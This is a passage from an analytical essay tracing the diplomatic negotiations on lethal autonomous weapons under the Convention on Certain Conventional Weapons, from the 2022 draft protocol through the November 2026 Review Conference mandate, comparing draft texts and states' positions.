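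The argument is stronger against a total ban than against the 2022 draft, which permits autonomous functions as long as an operator can supervise the weapon and abort its attack. The difficult case is when the enemy jams the operator's link to the weapon, because a party to the protocol would then have to do without a weapon that might have attacked more accurately than the alternatives.

### Would voluntary rules do?

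The United States defended its paper by citing the Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding text on private military companies, as an example of humanitarian law developing without a treaty. It thought voluntary principles had the best chance of consensus, and it insisted that agreeing on them would not rule out binding rules later.

Uruguay accepted that a code of conduct could build confidence but said it could not fill a gap in the law when a new weapon appears. Switzerland regarded voluntary measures as a supplement to binding rules. Other critics objected that "good practices" would come mainly from the experience of the big military powers, and that the countries where such weapons might be used had no say. In June, Ireland asked why the prohibitions in the US-led paper could not form the basis of a general treaty ban, but Iwamoto records no answer.

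Supporters of a treaty probably also feared that a voluntary text would reduce momentum for a binding one. This is Iwamoto's view, although he also considers a voluntary text the compromise most likely to win consensus. The Philippines tried to avoid choosing between the two by offering to put voluntary measures in an annex. Panama added that a government could let the group adopt a protocol by consensus and still decide for itself whether to ratify it.

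### How the 2022 report lost its substance

Damico's draft report had six paragraphs of substance, numbered 17 to 22. They covered weapons to prohibit, measures of control, human judgment, state responsibility, legal reviews and points for further work. Delegations went through them on 27 and 28 July, and Iwamoto records who objected to what:

- Russia called it premature to prohibit any weapons and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.
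- Japan wanted agreement on the use of weapons before any discussion of possessing, developing or deploying them. Argentina wanted to go the other way and add acquisition and transfer, both of which are in the sponsors' draft.
- India proposed deleting the paragraph on possible measures because states had not agreed on them. Uruguay wanted to keep it.
- China asked that the rules take account of each country's circumstances, including its level of technology.
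- The United States wanted the text to refer to the planning of attacks, since commanders take many decisions before anyone uses the weapon.
- Chile and Mexico wanted to remove "good faith" from the description of the human judgment required, fearing that it would let people escape accountability.
- Pakistan wanted to delete the passages on risk assessment and legal reviews. It argued that the group's job was to secure meaningful human control.

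Most of these were amendments from delegations that could have accepted the text. Russia objected to including any prohibitions or regulations in the report. Boulanin adds that Cuba, and to some extent India, also remained critical of most of the text. Cuba's criticism is odd because it had told the session that two-thirds of the delegations present wanted a legally binding instrument.

The group also debated whether its report should call the Convention "the" or "an" appropriate forum for the subject. The seven European states wanted "the", and Argentina, India and South Korea agreed. The United States was content with "an", the wording in the 2019 guiding principles. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* says the group lost half a day to this debate.

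Procedural disputes took up more time. On 28 July Russia tried to stop a campaign group from commenting on the draft report, arguing that observers may speak but not propose changes. Damico ruled against Russia. When Russia persisted, he treated this as an appeal, found no consensus for overturning his ruling and gave the campaigners the floor. Russia relied on the consensus rule more than any other state, but this time the rule worked against it. According to Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, Russia also wanted the report to record that the group had discussed substance on only two days of the year.

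On the last day, Damico met delegations privately. Stop Killer Robots reports that he returned at 17:15 with a new text that omitted all six paragraphs. The meeting moved to a room without interpreters or a webcast, where Russia demanded that campaigners leave. At least eleven states objected, including Britain, Canada, Pakistan and the United States, and Damico let the campaigners stay. Russia then refused any amendment to the new text, even to correct its grammar. The group adopted it at 22:00.

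In its conclusions, the Group of Governmental Experts (2022) listed the options that delegations had discussed, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, without endorsing any. It also recognised that states are responsible for their wrongful acts and must comply with humanitarian law. The 2022 draft appears only in the annexed list of documents. The group recommended that its successor "intensify" the consideration of proposals, and left the number of meeting days to the parties' annual meeting in November. At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany asked for twenty days, but Russia insisted on ten, and the parties settled on ten.

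### The 2023 draft

The sponsors submitted a new version for the May 2023 session. UNODA lists fourteen sponsors: Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. They include all eleven sponsors of the 2022 draft. Of the three additions, only Colombia was new to the group.

Medeiros and Poty (2023), in *The CCW Review Process Within Arms-Producers and Non-Producers*, summarise several of its measures. The duties to review weapons that change through self-learning and to assess risks across a weapon's life cycle closely match the 2022 draft, as does the voluntary sharing of good practices. Other measures seem to differ. The 2022 draft required parties to be transparent about "all aspects" of development, whereas the summary refers to adhering to a principle of transparency, which may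 be a concession to governments with military secrets. Parties would also adopt further regulatory measures to ensure full compliance with humanitarian law and uphold accountability. The protection for technology also seems wider, covering research, production, procurement and transfer as well as peaceful use.

Medeiros and Poty do not discuss the ban or the definitions, so their summary does not show whether the sponsors replaced the "and" that weakened the ban in 2022. The 2022 wording is therefore safer to compare with the main rival text of 2023.

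### The American-led "draft articles"

The rival text was *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States and the five co-sponsors of its 2022 paper submitted and Poland later joined. The six had moved somewhat closer to the sponsors' position since the previous year. Their new text is set out like a treaty, has seven articles like the sponsors' 2022 draft, and includes the word "prohibitions" in its full title. Its working definition covers weapons that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. The sponsors could have accepted most of that definition, apart from the word "lethal".

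Both texts condemn weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering. Read literally, the 2022 ban does not cover a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians if its operator can abort the attack. The draft articles go further and prohibit states from developing or using any weapon that is incapable of lawful use, even if an operator can abort the attack.

The positions reverse for a weapon that can be used lawfully but that nobody can stop. The sponsors would require meaningful human control throughout the weapon's life, but the draft articles would not. Under the articles, developers must make a weapon's effects predictable and controllable only as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances, and monitoring the weapon is just one precaution that commanders may find feasible. The articles would therefore probably allow the munition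 over the empty desert.

Under the proposed rules, combatants could rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if they did so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance was lawful might depend on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives were and how urgent the situation was. Chile and Mexico had objected to "good faith" the year before because it might excuse too much. Under another provision, commanders might need to consider an autonomous weapon when using one would be a feasible precaution, which made the American argument about precision part of the proposal.

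The draft articles give commanders more practical guidance than the sponsors' 2022 draft. Before an attack, for example, a commander should consider which civilians might be in the area while the weapon is operating, how well it recognises targets and how much danger it poses to anyone nearby.

Under Article 7, the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Where they say "must", a state is bound only if existing law already binds it. This was an advantage for the six governments, which could endorse the text without taking on new duties. The sponsors considered it the main defect, because a government could endorse the text and continue to deny that the law requires human control.

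### The report of May 2023

The group met in March and on 15–19 May. Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, noted that states' positions had shifted somewhat in March but that the heavily militarised states still resisted binding rules. In May, delegations negotiated the final report until late on Friday night.

The experts' report mainly concluded that states must comply with humanitarian law when they use autonomous weapons. Acheson (2023) writes in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that the report does little more than that. It suggests that states should, "when necessary", adopt limits, such as on the types of target a weapon can engage. This goes slightly further than the group did in 2022, but each state decides when a limit is necessary. The experts did not call for a ban on weapons that target people, and they left the next mandate to the annual meeting in November.

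Acheson also accuses opponents of a treaty of circular reasoning. They say that existing law is sufficient, but also that it contains no inherent ban on autonomous weapons because it does not mention them. A government can hold both views without contradiction, since general rules might regulate these weapons adequately without banning any of them. The charge of circularity fits the report better, because the report tells states to obey humanitarian law, which already bound them before the experts met. That does not help a government decide whether the law allows it to launch a weapon that no one can recall.

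## From the draft to the decision of November 2026

The Convention's annual meeting of November 2023 gave the expert group a new task. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) instructs it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase made the compromise possible because supporters of a treaty could work on what looked like its contents, while opponents could take part without conceding that the result would bind them. The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

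The experts were to take account of "proposals presented by High Contracting Parties". These included the 2022 and 2023 drafts, which had no priority over the American-led articles. In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested working from a single "rolling text" instead. He later told a preparatory meeting that he had compiled it from states' proposals and the group's earlier work, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The sponsors had wanted the group to discuss treaty language, and it now did so for most of three years, but the language was the chair's and any government could insist on removing a passage.

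### The 2022 draft and the chair's text

One version of the GGE on LAWS's rolling text is dated 18 December 2025. It was provisional, because nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The group adopted its final report, with a shorter set of elements, on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the report's definition. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, summarises other elements. Delegations described what the group had left out.

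| | 2022 draft | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Autonomy in selecting, targeting and engaging, without human intervention | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Similar, but the engagement must be one that "results in loss of life" |
| Human control | Duty to keep meaningful human control, including the power to abort | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgment; ability to stop the weapon where feasible |
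| Prohibitions | Weapons outside human control "and" in breach of humanitarian law | Weapons that cannot comply with the law, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | No separate ban on weapons with unpredictable effects |
| Weapons review | Duty to review new and modified weapons | States "should" review new, acquired and significantly modified weapons | No agreed rule on modified weapons |
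| Bias in data | Duty to avoid data sets that can perpetuate social bias | States "should" reduce bias "as much as possible" | Measures against bias in data and AI models |

The chair drew on many governments' papers, so a match does not show that a passage came from the 2022 draft.

The definitions are similar. The later texts keep the word "lethal", but under the rolling text, using a weapon only to destroy objects did not exclude it from the definition. The September report adds an exclusion for cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the moment. The loitering munition from the earlier sections would still be covered, because its commander chooses only a type of target.

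Sari finds a new problem in the September wording. Earlier versions required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The new wording requires only that the components operate together. In den Bosch said the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors and weapons, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could help find a target, and states might then have to review the sensor's legality.

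The rolling text's provisions on human control were weaker than the 2022 draft's in one respect and more practical in another. They called for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to destroy or disable itself. A munition with a one-hour timer and no link to its operator could meet that standard, but it fails the 2022 test. The rolling text also listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, which the 2022 draft lacks. It advised states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, rules out recommending their use against people. The sponsors had held that position in 2021 but dropped it.

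The September report kept limits on targets, time and area. France told the preparatory meeting that the report lacked limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment. According to Italy, people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A government could argue that choosing the settings before launch is enough.

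The rolling text avoided both drafting faults in the 2022 ban. Each prohibition stood on its own, and the test was whether a weapon *could* comply with the law. States were also not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that failed the test, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. But the text did not prohibit a weapon merely because it was beyond human control. In this respect it was closer to the American-led articles of 2023 than to the sponsors' draft.

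Delegations disagreed in September about what remained in the text. France saw "clear prohibitions", and Spain said the report followed the two-tier approach, but Cuba complained that this approach was missing. Brazil said the group had diluted the prohibitions and dropped the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, along with references to reliability, predictability and traceability. According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that the experts had only restated general principles of humanitarian law. These accounts are consistent if the remaining prohibitions cover only what was already illegal.

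The rolling text's section on weapons review was wider than the 2022 article because it included weapons that a state buys, but it was only a recommendation. France and the United States said afterwards that the group had not agreed on reviews of modified systems, which were the sponsors' way of dealing with weapons that keep learning.

The later texts are easiest to apply on the question of bias. A developer can show that it took steps to reduce bias, but could hardly meet the strict duty in the 2022 draft. The later texts also add "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a machine too much. The December version omits the 2022 draft's references to race and gender. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on preventing bias in the final report.

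### Who weakened the report

Austria said that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026) names the United States and Russia, citing a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Reuters had also reported on the final day that American and Russian opposition put any agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

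The United States said instead that the group had run out of time on some subjects. It praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment as real advances. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", and Germany thought it excellent given how easily the process could have failed. Their praise had some basis, since the 2022 report had contained almost no substance. But the elements were not binding. Türkiye said so before joining the consensus, according to a United Nations transcript, and Panama made the same point a week later.

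### Three measures of support

Support for negotiations was growing in the meantime, but the published figures measure different things.

Some states said they were willing to negotiate from the chair's text. In September 2025, 42 of them said in a joint statement that they were prepared to "move ahead towards negotiations" in the Convention "on the basis of the rolling text", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Varella (2026) put support at over 40 states when the March 2026 session began. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that had expressed "readiness to move forward to negotiations based on the text". Of these, 66 were parties to the Convention, just over half its membership. The text left its own legal form open, so these states did not necessarily all insist on a treaty.

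Many more states backed resolutions on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, where 156 voted for one in 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. This resolution called on the Convention's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. These resolutions do not bind states, and a government can vote for talks without promising to accept a treaty.

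The most demanding measure is support for a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states halfway through the Review Conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Even if that count is slightly too high, the supporters' problem in November was the consensus rule rather than a shortage of votes.

### Proposals for the next mandate

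In a paper dated 4 November, the United States said it wanted a non-binding instrument, because governments could update one easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The experts would have until the end of 2029 to produce a first version and would report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings in 2027. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes in the negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. Of the seven, only Panama had sponsored the 2022 draft. In September, the Philippines and Colombia, both sponsors of the 2023 draft, had also called for a negotiating mandate.

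Peru, another of the 2023 sponsors, chaired the conference committee responsible for autonomous weapons. In September, Peru had asked for a mandate to turn the agreed elements into more specific provisions on what to prohibit and what to regulate. It wanted the mandate to be ambitious but broad enough to win general support, and it did not insist on a particular legal form. A separate proposal in the conference documents would have given negotiators until 2028 to draft a protocol.

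The larger European states had become more willing to negotiate since 2022, when seven of them left the legal form open. Belgium, France and Germany had joined Singapore in a paper whose options ranged from continuing the old mandate to using Article 8, which lets a majority call a conference. France preferred a negotiating mandate but said it would consider others. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a digest of Guardian reporting, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October.

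Russia wanted the group to continue, but only as "a forum for discussions".

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November under a Swiss president, Julian Thöni, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. The dispute was over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected Russia's move. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported the day before that Russia would object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak, and that the European Union's right to speak was in question. Russia had used a similar objection to disrupt the annual meeting in 2024.

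The talks on autonomous weapons went ahead even though the parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure. The parties also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration and could not formally review how the Convention was working.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of those talks. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the details are less certain than the outcome. The proposal for a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

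On Friday afternoon a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seem to have understood, since the Convention is itself a framework. Supporters of a treaty then gave ground repeatedly:

1. The "framework protocol" became simply a protocol.
2. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
3. The presumption disappeared.
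4. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia had reportedly objected to both terms in the fourth version. Its head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended just before 5:00 on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again citing the Guardian.

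Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but the account of the last hours describes only Russia holding out. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report from Friday evening, named Russia among the countries stalling. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States had openly argued against a binding instrument, so it may have welcomed the result. It is unclear whether it would have vetoed the word "negotiate" if Russia had not objected.

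### The mandate of 21 November

The conference endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to develop an instrument from them by consensus, still without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. 日本時事新聞 compares the decision with the main proposals, using the final document posted by the UN disarmament office.

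| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | Protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference documents | Protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

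The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the annual meeting that November. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will also return to the 2022 argument over whether humanitarian law needs to be codified and developed at all.

This is a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which required only elements. The experts already had to "elaborate" measures under the mandate for 2022, but the requirement to elaborate an instrument, within two years, is new. Russia or any other party can still block the recommendation of a protocol in the expert group, and block it again when the parties meet.

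The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, presented the decision as a possible route to an agreement. The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity but saw the number of states that had wanted negotiations as a strong signal. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement". That is too harsh, because the mandate has a deadline and a definition to start from, but it does not oblige any state to accept new rules.

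### Inside or outside the Convention?

Human Rights Watch had argued in 2022 for negotiating a treaty outside the Convention, and the result in Geneva revived the idea. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to work outside the Convention. Supporters could start a separate process, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or use the General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. Russia would have no veto in either. A new treaty could also admit states that have not joined the Convention. Nigeria, a sponsor of the 2022 draft, had signed but not ratified the Convention when it attended the 2023 annual meeting.

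The usual reply is that only the Convention brings the main military powers together. India, Japan and South Korea all defended it on such grounds in September. Singapore made the argument most clearly, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out of it. 日本時事新聞 applies this argument to Japan, which could be bound by rules that did not apply to China, North Korea or Russia.

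The events of 2026 partly support the reply. Russia, the United States, China and India all accepted a common definition and a statement on human judgment, which a process outside the Convention would probably not have achieved. But the text they accepted creates no obligations, and Russia could decline a protocol negotiated inside the Convention as easily as a treaty made outside it. Including Russia in the talks gives other states a chance to persuade it, but in November a long series of concessions did not secure even the word "negotiate".

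That favours leaving, if enough states would follow. The 163 votes in October do not show that they would, since the resolution asked the Convention's own parties to negotiate. In September, before Russia's refusal, South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, and Colombia, a sponsor of the 2023 draft, also wanted the work to stay inside the Convention. A treaty outside the Convention would not need Russia, but it would be much weaker without countries like South Africa and Colombia.
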